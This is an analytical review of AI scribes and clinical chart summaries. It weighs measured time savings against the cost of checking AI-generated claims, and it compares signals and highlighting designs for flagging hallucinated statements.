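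Privacy is the main argument for deleting recordings quickly. In *Data Retention in Aura AI Scribe*, Jaimal Soni defends limits of 30 to 90 days by citing the "minimum necessary" rule in HIPAA, the American health privacy law. He reads the rule as a reason not to store a second copy of patient information longer than needed. Atiku notes that voices are especially sensitive because they can identify a person. A recording also keeps everything patients tell their doctors, including things that don't belong in the chart.

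A recording could help or hurt a surgeon in a liability case. It could prove that she warned her patient about bleeding, or that the patient mentioned taking a blood thinner and the surgeon missed it. Microsoft leaves open whether a scribe's output belongs to the legal record or whether lawyers can demand it in a lawsuit, and advises hospitals to ask their own legal teams.

Keeping the audio helps with quality control. Mikata Health's *Data Retention* warns that choosing one-day deletion limits the company's ability to investigate problems. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies should have several reviewers compare notes with transcripts, which requires keeping the transcripts. Keeping only the transcript would protect privacy better than keeping the audio, but reviewers, like the surgeon, would then miss misheard words and speaker mix-ups. A hospital could instead delete most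 recordings quickly and, with the patients' consent, keep a small share longer.

Once the recording is gone, the signed note becomes the only evidence of what the patient said. Suppose the surgeon signs the draft with "Not on a blood thinner" still in it. A month later, an anesthesiologist reads a chart summary that repeats the line and links to the surgeon's note. The linked passage supports the claim, so a program such as VeriFact would pass it. The anesthesiologist can ask the patient, but nobody can check the note against the original conversation.

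### How much review do the sixteen minutes include?

The largest study of the time that scribes save is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026). It covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025, 1,809 of whom were given access to a scribe. The researchers compared how the two groups' times changed. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 minutes less on documentation (95% confidence interval, 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 minutes less in the electronic record overall. Their work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the groups may have differed in ways that the analysis couldn't adjust for.

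The 16 minutes saved is an average over all clinicians with access to the scribe, however little they used it. Those who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that these frequent users made up 32% of the total, but the total includes 452 clinicians whose use nobody measured. Without them, the share is 43%.

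Rotenstein and colleagues took their times from Epic's usage data. Epic presumably counts reading and correcting a draft in its note editor as documentation, so the 16 minutes already account for that review. Review in other software probably doesn't count. Abridge, one of three scribes in use at the five sites, instructs clinicians to check notes against the recording in its own web editor.

The study measured only the net time saved, so it doesn't show how long the review took. The saving averages one minute per visit over 16 half-hour appointments. The scribe might have saved the clinician four minutes of writing and added three minutes of review, or saved a minute and a half and added 30 seconds.

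Smaller studies suggest that review uses up much of what clinicians save on typing:

- In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026), emergency clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with AI. But the 164 who wrote both kinds of notes spent about as long actively editing either one, a median of 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without.
- In a simulation, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), typing fell from 329 seconds to 99, while the work after the conversation rose from 155 seconds to 209, a difference that could be due to chance. The scribe needed about 29 seconds to write each note.
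- In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* (2026), revising the draft took 15.2% of the length of the consultation, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit.

At McLeod Health, a hospital group in the Carolinas, the median time 23 clinicians spent in the note per appointment fell from 2.8 minutes to 2.0 (Frost, 2026, *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*). There was no control group. In those two minutes, clinicians have to read the draft, correct it and add anything that nobody mentioned aloud. Reading alone takes about 45 seconds per note, according to the estimate in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), where the drafts had a median of 168 words. That leaves a little over a minute for everything else. Reading the transcript of a ten-minute conversation would take about six minutes,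 and listening to the recording would take ten.

So most of the review behind the 16 minutes was probably done by reading the note and relying on memory, perhaps with an occasional look at the transcript. Rotenstein and colleagues didn't count errors in the signed notes, so some of the time saved may have come from skipped checks.

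## When does checking cost more time than the summary saves?

A clinician saves time by reading a summary instead of the chart, but spends some of that time checking it. A simple model shows how long she can spend checking before the summary no longer saves time.

### The break-even point

Net time saved = *T*₀ − *T*₁ − *n* × *q* × *c*

- *T*₀ is the time she would spend on the chart without the summary.
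- *T*₁ is the time it takes to get the summary and read it.
- *n* is the number of claims in the summary.
- *q* is the share of those claims that she checks.
- *c* is the time each check takes.

Setting the net saving to zero and solving for *q* gives the share she can check before the summary starts to cost her time:

*q*\* = (*T*₀ − *T*₁) / (*n* × *c*)

If *q*\* is 1 or more, she can check every claim without losing time. If it is negative, getting and reading the summary takes longer than her usual chart review, so she loses time even if she checks nothing.

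Suppose the knee surgeon gets a 250-word summary with 20 claims. The software takes 20 seconds to write it and she takes a minute to read it, so *T*₁ is 80 seconds. If she would otherwise spend 3 minutes 22 seconds on the chart, as the New York clinicians did on average, she has 122 seconds left for checking. Checking all 20 claims at 15 seconds each would take 300 seconds, so *q*\* is 41%, or eight claims.

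The table shows how many of the 20 claims she could check at other speeds. The check times are guesses: about 5 seconds to glance at a preview, 15 to open a note at a highlighted sentence, and 60 to search a linked note for the right passage.

| Usual time on the chart | 5 seconds per check | 15 seconds per check | 60 seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s (the faster New York clinicians) | 7 | 2 | 0 |
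| 3 min 22 s (the average) | All 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 min 58 s (the slower ones) | All 20 | 18 | 4 |

A link that opens a specific sentence instead of a whole note can matter as much as a better language model. Waiting time matters too. Yeh and colleagues found that one in ten Scout tasks at Duke took longer than 153 seconds, three-quarters of the time an average chart review took in New York. Clinicians lose less time if they can do something else while they wait.

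The formula assumes that the summary replaces the notes. If the surgeon reads the summary and then the same notes as before, *T*₁ is extra time. The formula also leaves out the time she spends correcting errors she finds, which can be substantial. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot in which GPT-4o wrote patient histories from PDF documents. Clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found 45% of the summaries not thorough enough. The pilot didn't clearly show that the tool reduced their mental workload.

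### What an unchecked error costs

By this formula, a surgeon always saves the most time by checking nothing. To correct for that, the model needs a price for the errors she misses. Let *e* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, and *h* the average cost of an error that gets through, expressed in minutes so that it can be compared with time. The expected cost of missed errors is then

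*n* × *e* × (1 − *q* × *d*) × *h*

One more check is worth making if its cost, *c*, is less than the loss it prevents on average, *e* × *d* × *h*.

In Duke's hand check, four of 187 claims could have misled a clinician, so *e* was about 2.1%. If each check takes 15 seconds and always reveals the error, checking saves time when the average missed error wastes more than about 12 minutes. But clinicians in the *CARE* study left 44% of hallucinated sentences in place. If checks miss errors at that rate, the threshold rises to about 21 minutes.

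The surgeon should check some claims and not others, because their importance varies enormously. Suppose a wrong hemoglobin value would cancel an operation and waste two hours. Checking it is worth 2.1% of 120 minutes, or about two and a half minutes, so she should check it even if she has to search for the result. If a false mention of childhood eczema would waste one minute, checking it is worth about one second, which is less than a click takes.

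Converting the harm of a bleed into minutes is artificial, and it hides the fact that the surgeon spends the time while the patient suffers most of the harm. A surgeon who considers only her own schedule will check too little.

Two more costs complete the comparison. Omissions have an expected cost, *O*, which opening links doesn't reduce. And a clinician who works from the chart alone also misses things and misreads them, at an expected cost of *E*₀. The summary is worth using when

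*T*₁ + *n* × *q* × *c* + *n* × *e* × (1 − *q* × *d*) × *h* + *O* < *T*₀ + *E*₀

No study has measured every term, but several have measured the times.

### The trial at Duke

The strongest evidence that a linked tool saves time is the randomized trial of Scout by Gao and colleagues. Senior physicians in seven specialties each wrote a task and chose ten patient charts for it. In one task, participants prepared a cancer case for a meeting of specialists. In another, they listed what had changed since a kidney patient's last visit, and in a third they worked out whether a patient met the criteria for treatment-resistant depression.

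The 20 participants were seven attending physicians, three trainees, three advanced practice providers, and seven nurses or other specialized staff. None knew the patients. Each completed five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record, in random order, for 200 cases in all. They timed themselves with a stopwatch.

| Outcome | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
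|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case (geometric mean) | 9.67 min | 6.03 min | 37.6% shorter (31.1% to 43.5%) |
| Perceived workload, 0 to 100 | 32.8 | 24.1 | 8.7 points lower (5.5 to 12.0) |
| Completeness, 0 to 10 | | | 0.84 higher (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Accuracy, 0 to 10 | | | 0.20 higher (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Relevance, 0 to 10 | | | 0.05 higher (−0.33 to 0.43) |

A geometric mean gives less weight to a few very long cases than an ordinary average does. The researchers had decided in advance that Scout would pass on quality if it was no more than half a point worse than the record alone, and it passed on all three measures. The physicians who graded the work did not know which cases involved Scout.

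Participants were told to verify their work in Scout or in the ordinary record, and to stop timing when they would be comfortable having someone review the result for further action. The 6.03 minutes therefore include writing the prompt, waiting, reading and whatever checking each person chose to do. In the model's terms, the trial measured *T*₁ + *n* × *q* × *c* as a single number, so it can't show how much of the time went on checking. With that checking, the participants' work was about as accurate as work done from the record alone.

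Participants who used Scout rated their own performance 4.8 points lower out of 100, although the graders did not find it worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves. Frustration hardly changed, which they attribute partly to the effort of checking.

The trial has some common weaknesses. Scout's developers ran it at their own institution, each specialty had only two to six participants, and the person who graded a case had also written the task. Participants timed themselves and knew which tool they were using.

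The tasks are the larger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere. Participants were filling in templates, some with dozens of items, and Scout can return its answer in the requested format, so part of the time saved was writing time. Gao and colleagues expect larger savings on long jobs such as registry forms, and they may be right. If so, a surgeon who wants a quick look before an appointment should expect smaller savings. Even with Scout, a case took almost twice as long as the average New York chart review.

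### Under six seconds per claim

Scout saved an average of 3.64 minutes (218 seconds), so that much further checking would cancel the saving. Duke's hand-checked outputs had about 37 claims each, which leaves about 5.9 seconds of further checking per claim. The confidence interval for the time saved gives a range of about 5 to 7 seconds.

The time saved isn't enough to check everything again. Reading a 20-word passage takes nearly 5 seconds at 250 words a minute, not counting the time to open it and compare it with the claim. At 15 seconds per check, a participant could check 14 more claims, or 39% of the output, before using up the time saved. At the Stanford labelers' 2.4 minutes per label, she could check one.

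This calculation is only an illustration because the claim count comes from five outputs. If a typical output has half as many claims, the allowance doubles to nearly 12 seconds per claim, and if it has twice as many, the allowance falls to 3. Many everyday requests, such as asking whether a patient has had chemotherapy recently, produce much shorter answers.

A similar estimate gives an upper limit on how much checking participants could have done during the trial. An output with 37 claims might run to 400 words, which takes about a minute and a half to read. If the wait was 40 seconds, the median in later use, then about 3 minutes 45 seconds remained for writing the prompt, checking, and putting the answer into the template. Even if participants spent all of that time checking, they had an average of about 6 seconds per claim. Most probably checked some claims carefully and others not at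 all.

### The heart failure summaries in Boston

Verma and colleagues tested their heart failure summaries with eight physicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital and found no clear time saving. Each physician answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, sometimes with the ordinary record alone and sometimes with a summary added. The average time was 10.30 minutes without the summary and 9.45 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.46). Accuracy was 88.1% without it and 86.7% with it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

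The study was too small to rule out a useful saving. With about 30 questionnaires in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from one minute lost to almost three minutes saved, and the real range is wider because each physician contributed several questionnaires. The physicians also got faster with practice, from 12.50 minutes on the first case to 8.57 on the last.

When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. The more they relied on it, the faster they finished (rank correlation −0.62). Their answers from the summary were 88.0% correct, and their answers from the record were 86.4% correct. Verma and colleagues conclude that frequent users worked more efficiently without losing accuracy.

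That reading is reasonable, but the physicians chose when to use the summary. They probably used it for questions it answered clearly and went to the chart for the hard ones, which would make the summary look fast and accurate. They used it for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures but only 27.6% of those about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Physicians who stay in the summary also do no checking outside it, so the model predicts that they finish sooner, whether or not they are right to stay there.

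An experiment from before large language models shows how much time a summary can save when readers can't check it. In *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (2013) gave 21 doctors and final-year medical students paper files on two cancer patients who had died. One patient's file contained the hospital's documents. The other's contained only summaries that software had generated from data using fixed grammar rules and templates. The participants answered ten questions about each patient, such as when chemotherapy began.

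The summaries cut the answering time by just over half. The clinicians got 80% of the answers right with the summaries and 75% with the documents, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians using the summaries had no record to open, so *q* was zero, and this saving is probably close to the most that a summary of a file that size can offer. The participants didn't know that a computer had written the summaries, so they had no particular reason to distrust them.

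### Eighteen seconds per visit

The time savings look smaller outside the laboratory. At NYU Langone, Silberlust and colleagues compared the time that 17 outpatient clinicians spent reviewing charts in the three months before and after they got Epic's summaries. The average fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds. The 18-second difference is enough time to open one or two links, but it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.22).

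That average counts every clinician equally. The eleven faster reviewers saved one second per visit and saw three-quarters of the patients, so the average saving per visit was closer to 10 seconds. The six slower reviewers saved 49 seconds per visit, going from 5 minutes 58 seconds to 5 minutes 9 seconds. The model predicts this pattern, since people who spend longer on the chart have more time to save.

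The slower reviewers may have gained less than it appears. People chosen for being slow over three months will tend to look faster in the next three, because an unusually slow stretch rarely repeats. Silberlust and colleagues acknowledge this, but they had no control group that would reveal it.

Six of the 17 clinicians spent more time on chart review after they got the summaries. The researchers suggest that evaluating the AI's text took effort, or that some summaries arrived late or didn't suit how the clinician worked. Some of these clinicians may also have skipped the chart before and now read a summary. Epic's log would show that as an increase in review time, even if it was an improvement.

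The clinicians could also flag problems with individual summaries. Across the 444 summaries that received feedback, nobody reported a reference that did not match the text. This may be because the references were accurate, or because few clinicians opened them.

A hospital group in Hartford had a similar experience with its pilot of Epic's chart summaries, according to presentation notes that CT Lin (2026) posted in *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*. Use by outpatient clinicians dropped quickly, and the group shelved the tool for them. One summary mentioned a patient's weight loss but not the lung mass in a radiology report, because the tool mainly drew on notes. Another ran to six paragraphs without covering all of the patient's 21 problems, which makes *T*₁ long before any checking starts. The hospital teams, by contrast, were delighted with drafts of the hospital course.

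These are one attendee's brief notes, but together with the Duke trial they suggest that a summary saves more time when it replaces writing than when it replaces a short look at the chart. The evidence is mixed, since MedAgentBrief's discharge drafts saved Stanford doctors an average of only 2.9 minutes each, which was not statistically significant.

### A larger trial without results

The planned run of a UCLA trial that should settle the question for Epic's outpatient tool has ended, but the university doesn't appear to have published any results. UCLA randomly assigned 284 physicians and other clinicians to use the tool or work as usual for 90 days. The trial began on February 23, 2026, and was expected to finish in May, according to Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization*. Syfrah later listed it as still active past its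 expected completion date.

The design corrects the main weakness of the New York study. It has a control group, and the researchers balanced the two groups on how long their members already spent on chart review. If slower reviewers speed up equally in both groups, the tool didn't cause the speedup.

The results may still provide little evidence about checking. The main outcome is the workload physicians report, and the time measurements from Epic's logs are only exploratory. The registry entry lists no count of errors or opened links. If the group with summaries spends less time in the chart, the trial won't show whether the tool made reading more efficient or the clinicians stopped checking.

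### Stanford's ten minutes

Hospitals often estimate savings without timing anyone. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's chat window saves Stanford about $2.2 million a year in physicians' time. The calculation has four steps:

1. About 100 people use it each day, and each makes about three queries.
2. "If each query saves 10 minutes", that is 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, a day.
3. At $120 an hour, the median pay for a physician in California, 50 hours is worth $6,000.
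4. Over 365 days, that comes to about $2.2 million.

The researchers themselves present this as a conditional, potential value, but they didn't measure the ten minutes or subtract time for checking. The estimate also assumes the same use every day of the year. With 250 working days, it would be $1.5 million.

Ten minutes is much more than anyone has measured, and longer than the Duke participants took for a whole case without Scout. In their own paper, Shah and colleagues report that software that screens patients for transfer to another unit spares staff about 120 chart reviews a day, or roughly four hours, which is two minutes per chart. Screening for transfer is a narrower job than preparing for a visit, but many ChatEHR queries are also narrower.

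The result changes a great deal with the assumption. Everything else in this table is the same as in Stanford's calculation.

| Minutes saved per query | Where the figure comes from | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stanford's assumption | $2.2 million |
| 3.64 | Duke trial, per case | $800,000 |
| 0.3 | New York clinicians, per visit | $66,000 |

The last two rows probably overstate the time saved in one respect, because they count the saving for a whole patient on every query. A clinician who asks three questions about the same chart can't save the time of a full chart review with each one.

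Checking would reduce the value further. If ChatEHR users without source links spent a minute looking up each of five claims per answer, they would lose half of the ten minutes saved, which would halve the $2.2 million value.

An average query costs Stanford $0.16, the same as about five seconds of a physician's time at $120 an hour, so checking a single claim can cost more than generating the entire summary. Yeh and colleagues report that Scout's median cost per task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.27 in early August. Cheaper models will do little to lower the total cost of a summary unless they also reduce the time people spend on it.

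Users' estimates of time saved can't safely replace measured times. In a survey of 100 Scout users, respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient. Seven of the eight Brigham physicians expected summaries to save them time, although on average they had hardly saved any. The doctors who tried MedAgentBrief were further off. TechTarget reports that nearly a third estimated savings of more than 15 minutes per summary. In *The Daily Dose* (2026), a study of automated summaries in radiation oncology, respondents' estimated savings added up to about 560 minutes a day but didn't consistently correspond to shorter chart review. People may feel that the work is easier, which the Duke workload scores support, and report that as time saved.

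Saved time doesn't always lead to more work getting done. Eighteen seconds between two patients, for example, is too short to use for anything else. Shah and colleagues point out that saved minutes often come in such fragments, and that the four hours saved on transfer screening don't translate directly into extra work.

### A record nobody would have read

If the surgeon would never have opened the chart, *T*₀ is zero and the net time saved is −*T*₁ − *n* × *q* × *c*, which is negative even if she checks nothing. The 250-word summary takes her 80 seconds to read, and every check adds to that time. Multiplying the number of summaries by the hours a full reading would take would greatly overstate the time saved, because nobody was going to spend those hours.

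The summary can still be worthwhile, but in the model the gain has to come from reducing *E*₀, the cost of what she would have missed.

Omissions do her little harm, so the value of the unchecked summary depends on the true and false claims she takes from it. At Duke, the hand check found 183 true claims and four false ones, or about 46 true claims for each false one. Leaving aside her 80 seconds, the summary does more good than harm as long as the average false claim does less than about 46 times as much harm as the average true claim does good. If the detector is right that 11.79% of units in Epic's inpatient summaries are unsupported, there are only about seven and a half true units for each false one, so the margin is much thinner.

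These ratios overstate the summary's value, because many true claims are of no use to the reader. The surgeon gains nothing from reading that the patient had chicken pox, and she would have heard about the metformin in the consultation. Perhaps one or two claims in 20 tell her something that changes what she does. If so, Duke's 46 true claims per error include only two to five useful ones, though some of the errors will be just as irrelevant.

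There is limited evidence that summaries provide better information. Scout's clearest quality advantage was completeness, and some users report that it found things they had missed in their own review. The cancer diagnosis that ChatEHR found in outside records was also a gain in information, and Shah and colleagues say they did not try to put a value on benefits to patients. But the Duke participants who worked without Scout did read the chart. A study of unread charts would have to measure something else, such as how many surgeons learn about the apixaban before the operation with and without a summary.

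Checking an important claim is equally worthwhile whether or not the surgeon would have opened the chart, because *T*₀ doesn't appear in the rule *e* × *d* × *h* > *c*. A surgeon who would have ignored the record still gains about two and a half minutes' worth of protection from checking the hemoglobin. She is also the most likely to skip the check, because reading the summary already added to her work.

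## Does highlighting doubtful statements send clinicians to the right ones?

A surgeon with two minutes for checking can open the sources of about eight claims. Software can choose those eight for her by highlighting the claims most likely to be wrong. This requires an uncertainty signal, a score that tends to be worse for false claims than for true ones. Developers mostly use four such signals, and all four give good scores to some false claims, which are called confident errors.

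### Four signals and the errors they miss

The easiest signal to obtain is the probability the model gave each token when it wrote the summary, and the software highlights words that had a low probability. But a low probability only means that the model had several plausible ways to continue. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program in which this method highlights a function's name, which could have been almost anything, but not the error, a 1 that should be −1. In a chart summary, the model could write "had her gallbladder removed" or "underwent cholecystectomy", so either phrase may look doubtful even if the operation took place. And if the model attributes "Stroke at 62" to the patient instead of her mother, every word of the false claim can have a high probability.

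Another signal is disagreement among repeated answers. Semantic entropy, a well-known measure of this, groups the answers by meaning, so rewording doesn't count as disagreement. It then calculates *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose the model answers a question about the patient's latest hemoglobin ten times. If seven answers give 10.1 and three give 13.1, *H* is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If all ten give 13.1 and that value is wrong, *H* is still 0, the best possible score.

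In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens with a related score. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answered each general-knowledge question once and then 20 more times. For each claim in the first answer, an LLM judge worked out what share of the later answers contradicted it, ignoring those that didn't mention it. Five people then checked 2,000 of the claims against outside references.

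| Share of later answers that contradict the claim | Claims | Wrong, according to the human checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 20% to 40% | 122 | 36.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 66 | 47.0% |
| 60% to 80% | 81 | 72.8% |
| 80% or more | 169 | 87.6% |

The score ranks claims well, but the first row contains most of the claims, including about 91 of the 373 false ones. Highlighting all claims with a score of 50% or more would mark 15% of them and catch 61% of the errors.

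Chart summaries would probably be harder. If an invented gallbladder operation appears in one summary and none of the 20 others mentions it, this method gives it no score. Counting omissions as doubt would not help much, because summaries of the same chart differ in what they include, as Epic's regenerated ones do. Generating 20 extra summaries also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on that predicts the score from the model's internal states and adds less than 3% to the running time, but companies that sell their models as a service generally don't give access to those states.

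Unlike these two signals, a separate checker and a similarity score of the kind behind click-to-inspect's 0.70 threshold compare the finished summary with the chart. *CARE* tested both on the same summaries. For each signal, the software set the cutoff so that, on average, no more than 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged hallucinated sentence. The table shows the share of sentences it had to flag to meet that limit.

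| Signal | Consultations | Hospital stays | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-5-mini) | 13.7% | 13.5% | 22.6% |
| Small model trained to recognize entailment | 48.3% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Embedding similarity | 86.0% | 84.8% | 94.9% |

Embedding similarity is close to useless here, since checking 85% of the sentences saves a clinician little work over checking them all. The judge does much better, though its advantage may be smaller than the table suggests, because a model from the same family, GPT-5, labeled which sentences were wrong. On 46 documents that clinicians labeled, the judge flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they considered hallucinated.

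Most of the flags were still false alarms. Only 4.4% to 8.5% of the sentences in these three sets were hallucinated, so only 28% to 39% of the judge's flags pointed to an error. Duke's hand check found 35%. The judge's confident errors are those described earlier, such as misreading a passage the same way the writer did or accepting an outdated statement that is still in the chart.

### Forty claims, two errors, six marks

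Suppose a summary has 40 claims, two of them wrong, and the software highlights six, including one of the wrong ones. At 15 seconds per claim, a surgeon would need a minute and a half to check the highlighted claims, compared with ten minutes to check all 40.

One error remains among the 34 unmarked claims, so an unmarked claim has a 2.9% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for any claim before the software marked anything. A surgeon who treats unmarked text as checked is assuming a much larger reduction in risk.

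Whether highlighting helps a clinician depends on what she would have done without it. This section optimistically assumes that opening a statement's source link always reveals any error in it.

| What the surgeon checks | Time | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 claims | 10 min | 2 |
| 20 claims picked at random | 5 min | 1 |
| 8 claims picked at random | 2 min | 0.4 |
| The 6 marked claims | 1.5 min | 1 |
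| The 6 marked claims and 2 others picked at random | 2 min | 1.06 |

A clinician with two minutes to check a summary finds more than twice as many errors by checking the highlighted statements than she would without the highlighting. But if she used to check more than half the statements and now checks only the highlighted ones, she finds fewer errors than before.

Surgeons choose which claims to check by what matters for the operation. Suppose a summary contains two errors, a highlighted one in the date of an X-ray and an unhighlighted one in the hemoglobin, given as 13.1. A surgeon would normally look up the hemoglobin before any knee replacement. If she checks only the highlighted claims, she will catch the unimportant date error but miss the wrong hemoglobin.

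### What people do with the marks

The clinical evidence is limited. In the *CARE* study, clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences when the summary came with flags and 47% when it didn't. But the flags probably don't explain the difference, because in the summaries with flags, clinicians fixed 51% of the flagged hallucinated sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones.

The flags also saved no time, probably because the clinicians had to read the whole source anyway to look for omissions. In six questionnaires, their trust in the annotations averaged 3.8 out of 5. One clinician commented that they had rewritten most summaries from scratch and so relied on the annotations less.

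Outside medicine, the design of the marks makes a large difference. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two designs with 18 young adults, who read AI-written texts about people, events and science and could make five checks per text. One version labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other ranked the doubtful phrases, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it.

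| Outcome | Label on every sentence | Ranked phrases with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Checks spent on statements without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments on the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand, 1 to 7 | 5.56 | 3.94 |

The difference in correct judgments could be due to chance. Even with the ranking, which sent people almost only to real errors, they misjudged more than a quarter of the statements they checked. So readers can find the right sentence and still miss the mistake in it.

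The low number of wasted checks won't hold for a good chart summary, because Mei and colleagues excluded nearly flawless texts. If a summary contains only two errors, at least three of any five checks will go to correct statements, however well the statements are ranked. The study also had no group that saw unmarked text, so it shows only that a ranked list works better than a label on every sentence.

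Vasconcelos and colleagues had thirty programmers correct AI-written code with no highlights, with highlights on the least probable tokens, or with highlights on the tokens that other programmers were most likely to change. The probability highlights were no better than having no highlights. With the edit-based highlights, the programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes.

Hospitals could copy the idea by training a model on clinicians' corrections to summaries. The experiment tested it under favorable conditions, however, because the researchers had built their predictions from nine programmers' edits to the same code. Clinicians' edits are also a less reliable sign of errors. Many of the changes physicians made to AI-written notes at UC Davis were probably stylistic, so a model trained on them might learn to mark clumsy sentences. It also would not learn to mark the errors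 that clinicians routinely overlook.

#### Trust in the marks, and in the rest

Marks can also change what readers believe without helping them check. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults who use generative AI a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were deliberately wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw a confidence indicator, set to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

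Participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The meaningless confidence labels therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, although both effects were small. The differences between types of indicator disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than the others whichever indicator they saw.

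The participants were members of the public judging whole answers they could not verify, so their ratings are weak evidence about clinicians. The interviews before the experiment may be more useful to designers. Interviewees took a confidence figure such as 85% to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

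If a hospital's software highlights only doubtful statements, clinicians could assume that the unmarked text is correct. One of Mei and colleagues' participants admitted to not reading the unmarked content very carefully. In *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a paper on a tool that highlights fallacies on web pages, a participant worried that readers would assume the rest was fine. The paper links this to the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible. In a workshop for *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool that extracts data from ultrasound reports, a participant skimmed some sections because the software highlighted the evidence, though those highlights marked supporting text rather than doubtful statements.

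Each of these remarks comes from one person, but they fit the British breast-screening experiment, in which readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and advise designers to avoid any display that implies someone has verified the unflagged text.

Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also more likely to reject right ones. In a chart summary, where roughly two in three flags mark true statements, a surgeon too busy to open the links might discard several correct facts.

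### Ranking claims by harm

The four signals estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong, and the surgeon also needs to know how much it would matter. In the break-even model, the value of a check depends on the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. Here are four claims about the knee patient, with invented numbers:

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Minutes lost if nobody notices | Expected loss |
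|---|---|---|---|
| She had eczema as a child | 30% | 1 | 0.3 min |
| Her last knee X-ray was on May 12 | 20% | 5 | 1 min |
| She takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day | 3% | 100 | 3 min |
| She takes no blood thinner | 1% | 600 | 6 min |

Ranking the statements by doubt puts the eczema first and the blood thinner last. Ranking them by expected loss reverses the list, so the software would mark the drug dose before the date.

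Real errors differ about as widely. Among the AI summaries of emergency visits that Williams and colleagues examined, one turned a former drinker into a former smoker. Another reported a positive HINTS exam, an eye-movement test that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem, when the result was negative. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of the errors in Asgari and colleagues' study mattered. If that rate holds and 35% of flags are right, only about 15% of flags lead to an error worth catching.

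Ranking by harm also offers some protection against confident errors. The claim about the blood thinner might pass all four signals because dozens of old notes repeat it. A rule that always marks blood thinners would still send the surgeon to the source, where she could see that the note dates from June.

Ranking by harm moves some real errors down the list. *CARE* gives the example of a 33-sentence summary of a consultation with a man who has heart failure. The software flagged six sentences, including the only two that were wrong, which were about monitoring his blood pressure and a nurse's visit. It also flagged a correct sentence about a new heart drug, carvedilol, at 25 mg twice daily. Ranking by harm would put the carvedilol first, and a clinician with time for one check would find nothing wrong. Checking the dose still seems the better use of her time, because a wrong dose could hurt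 him and an invented nurse's visit probably would not.

Setting the harm scores is a harder problem. *CARE* counts every hallucinated sentence equally and leaves weighting by severity to future work. Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. A hospital could average such ratings for each type of claim. The scores would have to vary by specialty, as judgments about omissions do.

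If the software gives too much weight to potential harm when choosing what to mark, it will mark the same things in every summary, such as allergies, blood thinners and doses. Readers could then get used to the marks and stop looking at them. Limiting the number of marks and choosing the more doubtful of similarly important claims would reduce this, though nobody appears to have tested such a ranking with clinicians.

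### Marks and the flow of reading

The clinicians who tried click-to-inspect for Parambath and colleagues liked having no confidence indicators or citation marks, because this preserved the flow of reading. Six of the 18 people in Mei and colleagues' experiment worried that going from one marked phrase to the next could fragment their reading and weaken their grasp of the whole text.

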